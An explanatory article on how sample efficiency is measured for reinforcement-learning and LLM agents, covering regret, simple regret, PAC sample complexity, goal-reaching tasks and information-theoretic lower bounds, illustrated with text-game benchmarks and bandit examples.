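# Sample efficiency and regret: how many interactions an LLM agent needs in an unknown environment

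## What must an agent learn by acting in an unknown environment?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment, acts on it and adjusts its behaviour in response to the results. An agent is more sample-efficient the fewer interactions it needs before it acts well. One interaction is an action plus the observation and reward that the environment returns. The study of sample efficiency developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the consequences of their actions. It now also covers LLM agents, in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions. Researchers measure sample efficiency mainly by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start, and sample complexity, the number of interactions that is enough to find a nearly optimal way of acting.

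*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty text games with hidden rules to test whether LLM agents learn from experience. One of them, Poisoner, illustrates the problem an agent faces in an unknown environment. At each of three banquets, the player picks one dish from a menu of eight, and a king accepts or rejects it. The score runs from 0 for no accepted dishes to 100 for three. Nobody tells the player what the king likes. In the version that Li and colleagues scored, he accepts only food that is spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet, while sourness, saltiness and temperature make no difference. Every menu has at least one dish that meets all five conditions and at least one decoy that meets four. The player plays five rounds, with the same king but new menus each time.

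Even this toy game leaves few verdicts to spare. If each of the eight attributes is either present or absent and exactly five of them matter, the king could have any of 1,792 tastes. A yes-or-no verdict is guaranteed to rule out at most half of these. A player who relies only on verdicts therefore needs eleven in the worst case to be sure of the answer, and five rounds supply fifteen.

### The loop and its vocabulary

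The agent learns about the environment only through a loop. The environment presents an observation (the menu), the agent sends an action (serve dish 4), and the environment returns feedback (the verdict) and the next observation.

The *state* is the part of the environment's present condition that affects what happens next, such as which banquet it is and what is on the table. A *reward* is a number that rates the outcome, say 1 for an accepted dish and 0 for a rejected one. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always serve the first dish". An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, here three banquets, and its *horizon* is the number of steps it contains.

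The *value function* gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. A policy that pleases the king half the time has a value of 1.5 before the first banquet and 0.5 before the last. A policy based on his true taste has a value of 3 before the first. In tasks with no fixed end, a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 reduces each reward more the later it arrives. With a factor of 0.9, three accepted dishes are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) interpret the discount factor as the probability that the task continues after each step, so a factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten steps.

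Environments differ in how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. Suppose the cook offers the same eight dishes every night, and the king accepts each one with its own fixed, unknown probability. The player's choice tonight doesn't affect later nights, so the player only has to learn which dish the king is most likely to accept. This problem is called a *bandit*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, and the dishes are its "arms". If the menu changes from night to night, but the changes don't depend on what the player serves, the problem is a *contextual bandit*.

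Now suppose that a rejected dish makes the king suspicious, and that he is pickier at the next banquet. The action changes the state, so a reckless first choice can make the second and third dishes more likely to be rejected. Such an environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor, and the probabilities of the possible starting states. An agent in an unknown environment usually knows which actions are available but must learn the transition and reward functions.

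If the king's mood shows on his face, the agent sees the whole state. If he hides it, a refusal may mean a wrong dish or a bad mood, and the problem becomes a *partially observable* MDP. Because several different states could have produced the current observation, the agent needs some memory of what came before to choose well. Gazi and colleagues note that treating the entire history as the state is always a formal remedy. However, that state grows with every step.

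Poisoner states its goal, but *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) withholds both the rules and the goal. The prompt for its 70 text games opens with "We are not going to tell you the rules of this game", and the player is told only that certain unspecified states lead to the next level. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of problem with two functions. The transition function T gives the next state, T(s, a), after the agent takes action a in state s, and the completion test G gives G(s) = 1 when state s counts as success. The agent knows neither function, and uses its record of observations and actions to try to complete the task in as few interactions as it can.

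In these games, most of the difficulty lies in discovering T and G. When Battleday and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's dynamics and win condition, with no hints on strategy, it won 69 of 70 games, up from 18. This result covers only one model, and the games' texts are deliberately short to keep other difficulties small. Knowing the rules does not always help this much. In another of Li and colleagues' games, where the player assigns hotel guests to rooms, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correctly listed which placements were taboo, but then filled the rooms greedily until no safe one remained for a later guest.

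### Exploration, and two other obstacles

Each dish the agent serves may earn a point and also gives evidence about the king's taste. Earning points and gathering evidence can conflict. Suppose the king has accepted a dish that was hot, spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and unsweet. If the next menu includes an identical dish, serving it is safe but teaches the agent nothing. Serving a dish that differs only in being cold risks a rejection but shows whether temperature matters. The first choice is *exploitation*, acting on what the agent already knows, and the second is *exploration*, acting to gain information even if it means less immediate reward.

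Li and colleagues' logs contain good and bad examples. In one run, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compared the accepted dishes from its first two episodes and concluded that sourness was irrelevant. When the king then accepted a dish that was not hot, the model ruled out temperature too and moved on to testing saltiness. In another run, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. These are single runs, so they don't show how often either behavior occurs.

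Exploration can also end too early. In one run of a game about combining ingredients into gems, after one combination of high-grade gems failed, Claude Opus 5 wrote a rule against ever combining such gems and treated its list of recipes as complete. From then on it repeated a plan worth 426 points, although the best attainable score is 791.

Sometimes an agent learns what it needs from actions that bring it no closer to the goal. In one DiG-bench game, the player has learned to build a bridge but then meets a barrier too wide for it. The player switches to a sandbox mode, where steps don't count against the level's limit, and discovers that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. By then the real level can no longer be won, so the player waits out the remaining steps, restarts the level and crosses the barrier.

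The simplest methods for balancing the two aims ignore what the agent is still unsure of. Gazi and colleagues describe two. An *epsilon-greedy* agent usually takes the action that looks best, but sometimes takes a random one. An *explore-then-commit* agent tries every action equally often for a fixed period, then keeps taking the one that did best. In Poisoner, either agent would use some of its fifteen dishes on tests whose results it could already have worked out.

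Exploration determines what experience the agent collects. Abel distinguishes two further problems, which concern how the agent uses that experience. One is *generalisation*, the use of past experience in situations that differ from it. Every banquet has a new menu, so the agent gains nothing from remembering that dish 4 worked unless it also remembers that the dish was spicy, soft and unsweet. GPT-5 Mini's tendency to choose dishes from the top of the menu was at least as much a failure of generalisation as of exploration.

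*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier action deserves credit or blame for a later result. Abel's example is a student who studies for weeks, eats a bowl of cereal the night before the test, and aces it. Poisoner mostly avoids this problem because the agent sees the verdict immediately after each dish. If the game reported only the final score, the agent could infer from a 67 that the king had accepted two dishes, but not which two.

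*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of diagnostic experiments, uses nearly the same division, but with long-term consequences instead of credit assignment. It requires an efficient agent to handle all of them at once. An agent can do badly in an unfamiliar environment because it fails at any one of these, or because it plans poorly, so a low score alone is weak evidence that it explored badly.

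### What changes when the agent is a language model

A classical reinforcement learner typically starts with no prior knowledge, so a word like "spicy" is an arbitrary symbol to it. In the common modern form, the learner is a neural network whose weights encode the policy, and it learns by adjusting them as it receives rewards.

An LLM agent is built differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a language model plus a *harness*, the surrounding code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. The model can serve as the policy. The harness gives it the current state and the latest feedback as text, and the model returns an action.

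An LLM agent brings a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. It has read about kings and their tastes, and about changing one thing at a time in an experiment. This knowledge gives it a head start that no bandit algorithm has, but can also mislead it. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote one game to violate ordinary expectations, so that stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on exploration by LLM agents, addresses this problem with a prompt that instructs the agent not to assume how an action behaves and to trust the observation whenever it contradicts an assumption.

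An LLM agent's weights usually stay fixed while it acts. Some designs retrain the model on its own experience, but most rely entirely on *in-context learning*, the model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In the textbook case, the prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, and the model translates the next word. For an agent, the examples are its own past actions and their results.

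In Li and colleagues' experiments, models improved much more across episodes when they kept that record. The same models ran under two harnesses, one that wiped the record after every episode and one that kept the full history in the prompt for as long as it fitted. Li and colleagues compared average scores in the early and late episodes, on a scale where 100 is a reference score at or near the best known for each game. Without the record, Claude Opus 5 got worse by 5.1 points and Kimi K3 improved by 0.3. With it, Claude Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points and Kimi K3 by 16.9. Each setting had only three trials per game, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but both models did better with the record.

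An LLM agent that rereads its full history is in effect using Gazi and colleagues' remedy for partial observability, which treats the history as the state. It also has the same drawback, because the history keeps growing. A classical learner keeps the effects of old experience in its weights, but an LLM agent loses whatever drops out of its prompt. In 6.1% of Battleday and colleagues' runs with a basic harness, the history exceeded the model's limit and the harness cut the oldest steps.

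ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early design that influenced much of the later work. The model repeatedly writes out some reasoning, takes an action and reads the resulting observation, all in one growing transcript. The reasoning uses computation but no interactions, and the basic design carries nothing over from one episode to the next.

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) adds a step between episodes in which the model reviews the finished attempt and writes brief lessons about the rules it found, what worked, what failed and what to try next. The harness then includes the accumulated lessons in the prompt for later episodes.

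### Why interactions can be scarcer than computation

Many of reinforcement learning's best-known successes came in settings where interactions were very easy to collect. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation, where it could crash any number of times. Outside simulators, an operator can often buy more computation but may be unable to buy more interactions.

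Agents that interact with people are the clearest case. HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that Gazi and colleagues discuss, decides when to send someone a suggestion to go for a walk. Badly timed messages burden users, and those who tire of them can remove the app, which ends both the treatment and the learning. Data from earlier users helps only partly, because people differ and their phones and habits change within a few years. In an adaptive clinical trial, where the algorithm shifts new participants towards the treatments that have done well so far, each interaction generally requires a new participant.

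Machines and materials also limit how many interactions an agent can have. Zeng and colleagues name the cost of real-world experiments as one reason to want few interactions. If a chemical reaction takes a night to finish, a robot running one reaction at a time gets one result a day, however fast its model reasons. A service may also charge for every query. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) repeats Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' list of nine obstacles to real-life use, which includes limited samples from the real system and delays in the system.

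Some actions have lasting consequences. An agent on an unfamiliar website may press a button to find out what it does and accidentally place an order. *Look Before You Leap* therefore prompts the agent to track which actions it can and cannot reverse, though an agent that has never tried an action may have only its prior knowledge to judge by.

An agent tends to do the most damage early, when it knows least. Gazi and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee on its cumulative regret, the total over all interactions so far, may still perform very poorly at the start of learning. In healthcare, those early decisions affect actual patients.

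## How is interaction efficiency measured?

A count of interactions means little without a goal for the agent. Some agents have to earn as much reward as possible while they learn. Others only need to end up with a good policy, no matter how many bad results they get in testing. Researchers measure these goals differently, and the measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

A bandit with five arms can illustrate how interaction efficiency is measured. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. One arm gives 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four with probability 0.4. The agent isn't told which arm is the best.

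### Cumulative regret

In a bandit, the cumulative regret after T pulls is

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the arm the agent chose on pull t. Because the formula uses average rewards rather than observed ones, an unlucky pull of the best arm adds nothing to the regret. In the example, a pull of the good arm adds 0 and any other pull adds 0.2. An agent that chooses at random pulls a poor arm 80% of the time, so its regret grows by 0.16 per pull on average, or 16 over 100 pulls.

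An explore-then-commit agent tests each arm ten times, then spends its other 50 pulls on the arm that gave a reward most often, choosing at random if there is a tie. The 40 test pulls on the worse arms add 40 × 0.2 = 8 to its expected regret. Ten pulls per arm often aren't enough to tell 0.6 from 0.4, and with four worse arms to rule out, the agent picks the good arm only about 58% of the time. In the other 42%, it loses an average of 0.2 on each of its last 50 pulls, which adds about 4.2 to the expected regret. The total is about 12.2, clearly better than 16.

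The advantage is less impressive in a longer game. The agent never tests again, so it keeps losing 0.084 per pull on average, and after 10,000 pulls its expected regret is about 850. Its regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of pulls. To achieve sublinear regret, an agent would have to keep learning so that its average loss per pull shrank towards zero.

In an MDP with episodes, the comparison is between whole policies. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, apply the standard formula to LLM agents:

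Regret(K) = E[Σ (V*(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁))], summed over episodes k = 1, …, K

V*(s₁) is the value of the best policy from the starting state, and V^πₖ(s₁) is the value of the policy the agent used in episode k. In Poisoner, an agent that pleases the king half the time, instead of always, adds 1.5 to the regret in each episode. K is the number of episodes, so converting a bound from episodes to interactions requires multiplying it by the horizon, which is three in Poisoner.

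The formula also requires knowing V*. The designer of a toy game can calculate it, but nobody knows the best policy for most real websites or laboratories. Li and colleagues' reference scores are one substitute for V*, but if the true optimum is higher than the reference, an agent's real regret is larger than measured.

### Worst-case and Bayesian regret

An agent's regret depends on the environment M that it happens to face. There are two common ways to turn this into a single number:

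Worst-case regret = the maximum of R(T, M) over all environments M in some class

Bayesian regret = the average of R(T, M) over environments drawn from a prior

An agent that pulls arm 1 every time learns nothing. Its regret over 100 pulls is 0 if arm 1 is the good one and 20 otherwise, so its worst-case regret is 20. If the prior makes all five arms equally likely to be the good one, its Bayesian regret is 16, the same as for random play. But if the prior gives arm 1 a 90% chance of being the good one, its Bayesian regret is only 2, much lower than the explore-then-commit agent's.

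The figure of 2 depends on the accuracy of the prior. Arumugam and Griffiths make the usual assumption that the prior is well specified and that the true environment is among those it allows. Nobody can directly inspect an LLM agent's prior to check this, and in an environment like Li and colleagues' lunch-stealing game, the prior would mislead the agent.

A worst-case bound is also a Bayesian bound for any prior over the same environments, because an average can't exceed the maximum. Converting a Bayesian bound into a worst-case bound is harder. If the Bayesian regret is B, the regret in an environment with prior probability p can be as high as B/p. With a prior of 90% on arm 1 and 2.5% on each of the others, a Bayesian regret of 2 gives a limit of 2/0.025 = 80 for an environment where arm 3 is best, although no agent can lose more than 20. In some cases, the Bayesian bounds in *Learning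 to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) directly yield ordinary regret bounds.

### Simple regret and best-arm identification

Sometimes losses during learning don't matter. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a trial of treatments for a severe disease with the development of a cosmetic cream. In the medical trial, each test also treats a patient, so cumulative regret is the right measure. The cosmetics company tests several formulas before selling any, and cares only about the one it finally sells.

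Their measure for the second case is simple regret. After n pulls the agent recommends an arm Jₙ, and its simple regret is

rₙ = μ* − μ(Jₙ)

In the five-armed example, this is 0 for the good arm and 0.2 for any other. Suppose a third agent uses all 100 pulls for testing, 20 on each arm, and then recommends the arm that gave a reward most often. Its cumulative regret is 16, no better than random play. But it has twice as much evidence on each arm as the explore-then-commit agent, so it picks the good one about 74% of the time, compared with 58%.

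| Agent, after 100 pulls | Expected cumulative regret | Chance of recommending the good arm | Expected simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls and recommends at random | 16 | 20% | 0.16 |
| Tests each arm 10 times, then commits | 12.2 | 58% | 0.084 |
| Tests each arm 20 times, then recommends | 16 | 74% | 0.053 |

The agent that commits early has lower cumulative regret but higher simple regret than the agent that tests throughout. Which agent is better depends on how often its recommended arm will be used. If each agent keeps pulling its recommended arm, the one that tests throughout makes up its extra cumulative regret of 3.8 after about 120 more pulls.

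*Best-arm identification* is the stricter version of the problem, in which only the best arm counts as a correct answer. The agent tries either to minimize its chance of error with a fixed number of pulls, or to use few pulls while keeping its chance of error within a fixed limit. Bubeck and his co-authors object that a right-or-wrong criterion ignores how close the recommended arm comes to the best. If two arms had average rewards of 0.600 and 0.599, an agent could need an enormous number of pulls to tell them apart and would gain almost nothing by doing so.

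Bubeck and colleagues also prove that the conflict in the table is general. To make simple regret fall as fast as possible in the long run, an agent has to give every arm a constant share of its pulls. To keep cumulative regret low, it must pull each poor arm only about log n times, where n is the total number of pulls. An agent with logarithmic cumulative regret therefore has simple regret that falls at best like a power of n, while uniform testing makes it fall exponentially. This result applies to large n. For small and moderate n, they found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can also give the better recommendation, because they concentrate their few pulls on the arms still in contention. An LLM agent with a few dozen interactions may well be in that range.

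### PAC sample complexity

Sample complexity is the number of interactions an agent needs to reach a required quality. The standard framework is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Approximately" means the result may fall short of the optimum by at most a tolerance ε (epsilon), and "probably" means this must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the allowed failure probability.

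The literature uses the term for two different counts, and *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) defines both. In *best-policy identification*, the agent interacts, stops, and returns a policy that must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the number of episodes before it stops. In the five-arm example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the agent must name the good arm with 95% confidence. If it tests all arms equally, it needs a little under 60 pulls of each, or nearly 300 in all. With ε = 0.25 it needs none, because every arm is within 0.2 of the best.

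The second count has no stopping point. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, use a definition that Sham Kakade introduced in 2003, which counts the steps on which the agent acts badly:

Sample complexity = the number of steps t on which V^Aₜ(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε

Let V^Aₜ(sₜ) be the reward the agent can expect if it follows its current policy from state sₜ. A step is bad if this value is more than ε below the optimal value for that state. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the effective horizon. The definition does not limit when the bad steps occur or how bad they are, so an agent may make a mistake after acting well a million times. It also does not require the agent to signal when it has finished learning.

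For the explore-then-commit agent with ε = 0.1, each pull of a poor arm is a mistake. The agent makes 40 mistakes in the test phase, then either makes no more, with probability 0.58, or makes one on every later pull. A bound of 40 mistakes therefore holds with probability 0.58, far below 0.95.

### When one measure implies another

Regret and the PAC mistake count are different summaries of the same data. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines Δₖ as the gap between the optimal value and the value of the agent's policy in episode k. Regret is the sum of these gaps, and the PAC mistake count N(ε) is the number of them larger than ε. The same regret can come from a few large gaps or many small ones, which in healthcare could mean a few severe complications or many minor side effects. N(ε) counts the gaps above ε without measuring how large they are.

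In the episodic setting, low regret leads to a good policy. Choosing at random among the K policies the agent used in K episodes gives a policy whose expected gap is the average regret, Regret(K)/K. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that if regret is at most f·K^(1−α), about (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes are enough for an expected gap of ε. For example, if regret is at most 2√K, then f = 2 and α = ½, so an expected gap of 0.1 takes (2/0.1)² = 400 episodes.

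A guarantee that the gap is small on average is weaker than a guarantee that it is small with high probability. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that getting the PAC guarantee by this route requires average regret below ε × δ. With δ = 0.05, the 400 episodes become 160,000. This result concerns the worst environment in a class, and the conversion can be even more wasteful on particular environments. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) constructs cases in which running a low-regret algorithm and then extracting a policy takes arbitrarily many times more episodes than necessary. This happens because a low-regret agent avoids actions that look poor, even though it sometimes needs to try them, a problem Bubeck and his co-authors identified in bandits.

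Low regret does not limit the total number of mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake of size 1 in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and is otherwise perfect. After a million episodes its regret is only 20, but the mistakes never stop, so N(ε) is infinite for every ε below 1. Dann and his co-authors put this in medical terms: an agent with an excellent regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

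Dann and his co-authors prove that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small ε, even across all bandits with just two arms. Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose the arms have average rewards of 0.5 + ε and 0.5, and an agent usually gives up on the second arm after some finite number of pulls. If the second arm's average reward were instead 0.5 + 2ε, those few pulls could, by bad luck, look just as they did before, and the agent would abandon the better arm. This has some fixed probability greater than zero, and each time it happens the agent loses ε on every later pull, so its expected regret grows linearly. The agent can avoid this only by trying both arms forever, which makes the number of mistakes infinite.

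A PAC bound gives only a weak regret bound. Suppose an agent makes at most about 1/ε² mistakes, losing at most the horizon H on each, and loses at most ε in every other episode. Over T episodes, its regret is then at most about H/ε² + εT. The best choice of ε for a given T is around T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), whereas the best algorithms achieve order √T. For a million episodes, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. The T^(2/3) bound also holds only for the T used to choose ε. Many PAC algorithms stop learning once they are within ε of optimal and can go on losing almost ε per episode indefinitely; with ε = 0.25, an agent that pulls a 0.4 arm forever still satisfies the PAC definition.

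Dann and colleagues propose a stronger criterion, *uniform-PAC*, that closes most of these gaps. An ordinary PAC guarantee holds for one ε chosen in advance. A uniform-PAC guarantee must hold for all of them together:

with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) ≤ F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) for every ε > 0 at once

F is a polynomial that also depends on the numbers of states and actions and on the horizon. An agent that meets this condition can't settle for a policy that is merely within tolerance, because that policy would count as a mistake at a smaller ε. It also can't keep making rare large mistakes. If F grows like 1/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's policies converge to optimal ones and its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The criterion does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns *expected* regret. With probability δ, a uniform-PAC agent may fail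 and lose reward forever, which is enough to make its expected regret linear in T.

Dann and his co-authors also gave the first algorithm that satisfies it. Earlier low-regret methods used margins of error that widen as episodes accumulate, so they retry every action in every state infinitely often. The new algorithm's margins hold for all episodes at once without widening in this way.

All of these conversions rely on episodes that restart. If the environment never restarts and the aim is a high long-run average reward, *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) argues that there is no equally straightforward conversion from regret to a good policy.

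### Regret when the aim is to finish a task

Many tasks for LLM agents have a goal instead of a stream of rewards, such as booking a flight, fixing a program or reaching the next level. The *stochastic shortest path* problem models such tasks as a process in which every action has a cost until the agent reaches a goal state. The agent's actions determine how long an episode lasts, and some policies never reach the goal. A policy is called *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.

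Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, define the regret over K episodes as

R(K) = (total cost paid in K episodes) − K × (expected cost of the best proper policy)

If the agent fails to reach the goal in even one episode, its regret is infinite. If every action has a cost of 1, the total cost is the number of interactions, and the best policy is the one that reaches the goal in the fewest expected actions. Expected regret is then the expected number of interactions beyond what that policy needs. Suppose a task takes at least 12 actions and an agent takes 40, 25, 14, 12 and 12 in five successive attempts. It has used 103 actions where 60 would have been enough, so its regret is 43, of which 28 comes from the first attempt.

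Regret is measured against an optimal agent that already knows the environment, so even a perfect explorer will usually have some regret on its first attempt. Benchmarks for frontier agents tend instead to compare action counts with those of people, who also have to find out how the environment works.

The formula uses the costs the agent actually incurred rather than the expected cost of each policy it tried. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2019) explain why in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that loops without reaching the goal has an infinite expected cost, so under the episodic formula an agent would have infinite regret as soon as it started following one. In practice, the agent can notice that it isn't making progress and switch to another policy mid-episode, having incurred only the cost of the steps it took.

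They also show how other measures go wrong. Suppose an agent can either wait, at a cost of 0.1 per step, or finish the task at a cost of 1. Finishing is better, because the cost of waiting adds up forever. But waiting has the lower average cost per step, so an agent trained on that measure will never finish. A discount factor also weakens the incentive to reach the goal. Cutting every episode off after a fixed number of steps avoids infinite totals, but Tarbouriech and colleagues warn that it can lead a learner to settle on the wrong policy. A cut-off also hides how badly an agent failed, because one that gives up at a limit of 50 actions appears to have used 50, although it might never have finished.

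Low regret in these problems doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned a reliable policy. Picking one of its past policies at random doesn't work, because the agent may have abandoned that policy partway through an episode for going in circles. *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) shows that without a simulator, learning a near-optimal policy from a reasonable number of samples is impossible in general. It becomes possible if the agent can always go straight to the goal for a fixed penalty. An agent can therefore finish every episode and keep its regret low without ever having a fixed policy that someone else could safely use.

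### What the count includes

Strehl and his co-authors distinguish three resources that a learning algorithm uses: computation at each step, memory, and experience. Only experience is counted in interactions, while an LLM agent's tokens are a form of computation. For example, Arumugam and Griffiths' agent calls a model at the start of an episode to produce a hypothesis about the environment, again at each step to choose an action, and once more at the end to revise its beliefs. An episode of H steps therefore takes H interactions but at least H + 2 model calls.

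Tool calls are harder to classify. A call to a calculator doesn't interact with the environment, while a click on an unfamiliar website does. Searching the site's manual falls somewhere between, since it changes nothing on the site but reveals how the site works. Two counts are comparable only if they treat such cases alike. A single tool call can also contain many interactions, as when an agent runs a script that sends 200 requests to a server.

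The total should include failed attempts and practice. An agent that fails nine times at 50 actions each and then succeeds in 14 has used 464 interactions, even if the leaderboard shows 14. In the DiG-bench game with the barrier, sandbox steps don't count against the level's limit, but the agent still sends an action and receives an observation at each step.

Being able to restart gives an agent an advantage. According to Strehl and colleagues, the first proof that an agent can learn an unknown MDP from a polynomial amount of experience, in 1994, assumed an action that returns the agent to a fixed starting state. Later algorithms didn't need that action. A simulator is a bigger advantage than restarting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of collecting data. With a simulator, the agent can sample any action in any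 state, so it doesn't need to explore. In online learning, it has to reach a state before it can try actions there. In offline learning, it gets a fixed record of someone else's interactions and can't add to it. A bound on the number of samples in one of these settings doesn't carry over to another. An agent that can save and reload its position in a game at will has something close to a simulator, so its action count shouldn't be compared with that of an agent that can't.

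The largest omission from interaction counts is usually training. Suppose one agent trains on five million interactions in related environments and then needs 20 for each new task, while another has no such training and needs 500. The first agent is 25 times as efficient during deployment, but when training is included, it uses fewer interactions in total only after about 10,400 tasks, when its saving of 480 per task has offset the five million.

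Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If the agent was trained in a simulator, a patient or a robot's owner has good reason to care only about the 20. Someone who wants to know how well the agent learns needs both numbers, because a low count at deployment may come from good exploration or from training environments so similar to the new one that little was left to discover. In the five-armed bandit, an agent trained only on bandits where arm 1 was the good one would start with that arm and have no regret until it faced a bandit with a different good arm.

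## How few interactions can be enough?

Each interaction reveals only a limited amount about an environment, so an agent needs a minimum number of interactions, however well it reasons. This minimum is easiest to calculate when the feedback has no noise.

### Counting the possible feedback

Arumugam and Griffiths tested LLM agents on a combination lock with a code of three distinct digits, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible codes. After entering each digit, the agent learns whether it is correct, misplaced (in the code, but in another position) or absent. The agent has eight attempts to open the lock.

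An attempt produces one of at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 feedback patterns, and only the pattern with three correct digits opens the lock. If an agent makes no random choices, its first attempt can be right for only one code. If that attempt fails, the agent has seen one of 26 patterns, and its second attempt can depend only on that pattern, so it can be right for at most 26 codes. By the same reasoning, the third can be right for at most 26² = 676. The total is 1 + 26 + 676 = 703, which is 17 fewer than the number of possible codes, so the agent can't guarantee success in three attempts. An agent that makes random choices can't either, because the same count applies whatever those choices turn out to be.

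The real limit is tighter because if two digits are correct, the third can't be misplaced, as no other position is left for it. Three of the 27 patterns therefore never occur, and the total falls to 1 + 23 + 23² = 553. No agent can find a randomly chosen code within three attempts more than 77% of the time. Four attempts might be enough to guarantee success, but this count doesn't prove it, since there may be no attempts that divide the remaining codes evenly enough.

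If the agent instead learns only whether the lock opened, each failure rules out only one code. The search then takes 720 attempts in the worst case and 360.5 on average, and eight attempts succeed only 1.1% of the time. Longer codes widen the difference. With six distinct digits, there are 151,200 possible codes, and an agent without feedback on each digit may have to try them all. With that feedback, the counting argument rules out a guarantee in two attempts but not in three. The minimum number of attempts grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of possibilities when feedback is informative, and with the number itself when it is not.

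### Telling noisy arms apart

The lock's feedback is reliable, so the agent never needs to repeat a test. Bandits are different. In the five-armed bandit from the previous section, one arm pays out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, so a single pull is very weak evidence. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much evidence a pull gives on average for distinguishing a payout probability p from an alternative q:

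kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For 0.4 and 0.6 it is 0.081. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that this quantity determines how often a good agent must pull a poor arm in the long run. For arms that pay 0 or 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, state the result as

R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δₐ / kl(μₐ, μ*) in the limit of large T, summed over the poor arms

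Here Δₐ is the gap between the best arm's average reward, μ*, and arm a's, μₐ. An agent must therefore pull each poor arm about ln T / kl(μₐ, μ*) times. The theorem covers only agents whose pulls of poor arms grow more slowly than any positive power of T on every such bandit. This condition excludes an agent that always pulls arm 1, which happens to be the best.

The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on an arm too soon. Suppose the agent abandons an arm after N disappointing pulls. If the arm's true average reward were slightly above 0.6, results this poor would occur with probability about e^(−0.081N), and the agent would then lose reward on almost every later pull. To keep the expected loss small, this probability must be around 1/T, which gives N = ln T / 0.081. For T = 10,000, this means about 114 pulls of each poor arm and a total regret of about 91.

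For T = 100, the same formula gives 57 pulls of each poor arm, or 227 in all, although the agent has only 100. The theorem describes the limit of very long runs, so the formula is little use for short ones. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) show in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that regret first grows almost linearly, while the agent pulls all arms about equally often. A transition follows as differences between the arms become visible, and growth becomes logarithmic only in a final phase, which many applications never reach. In their simulation of a six-armed bandit, a standard algorithm's regret stayed below the supposed lower bound unless T was extremely large.

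They also prove a bound for the early phase, which applies to any agent that, on every bandit, pulls the best arm at least as often as random choice would. Until T reaches 1/(8 kl(μₐ, μ*)), such an agent must give each poor arm at least half of an equal share of the pulls. The bound covers only the first pull in the five-armed example, but it would cover the first 156 if the payout probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49.

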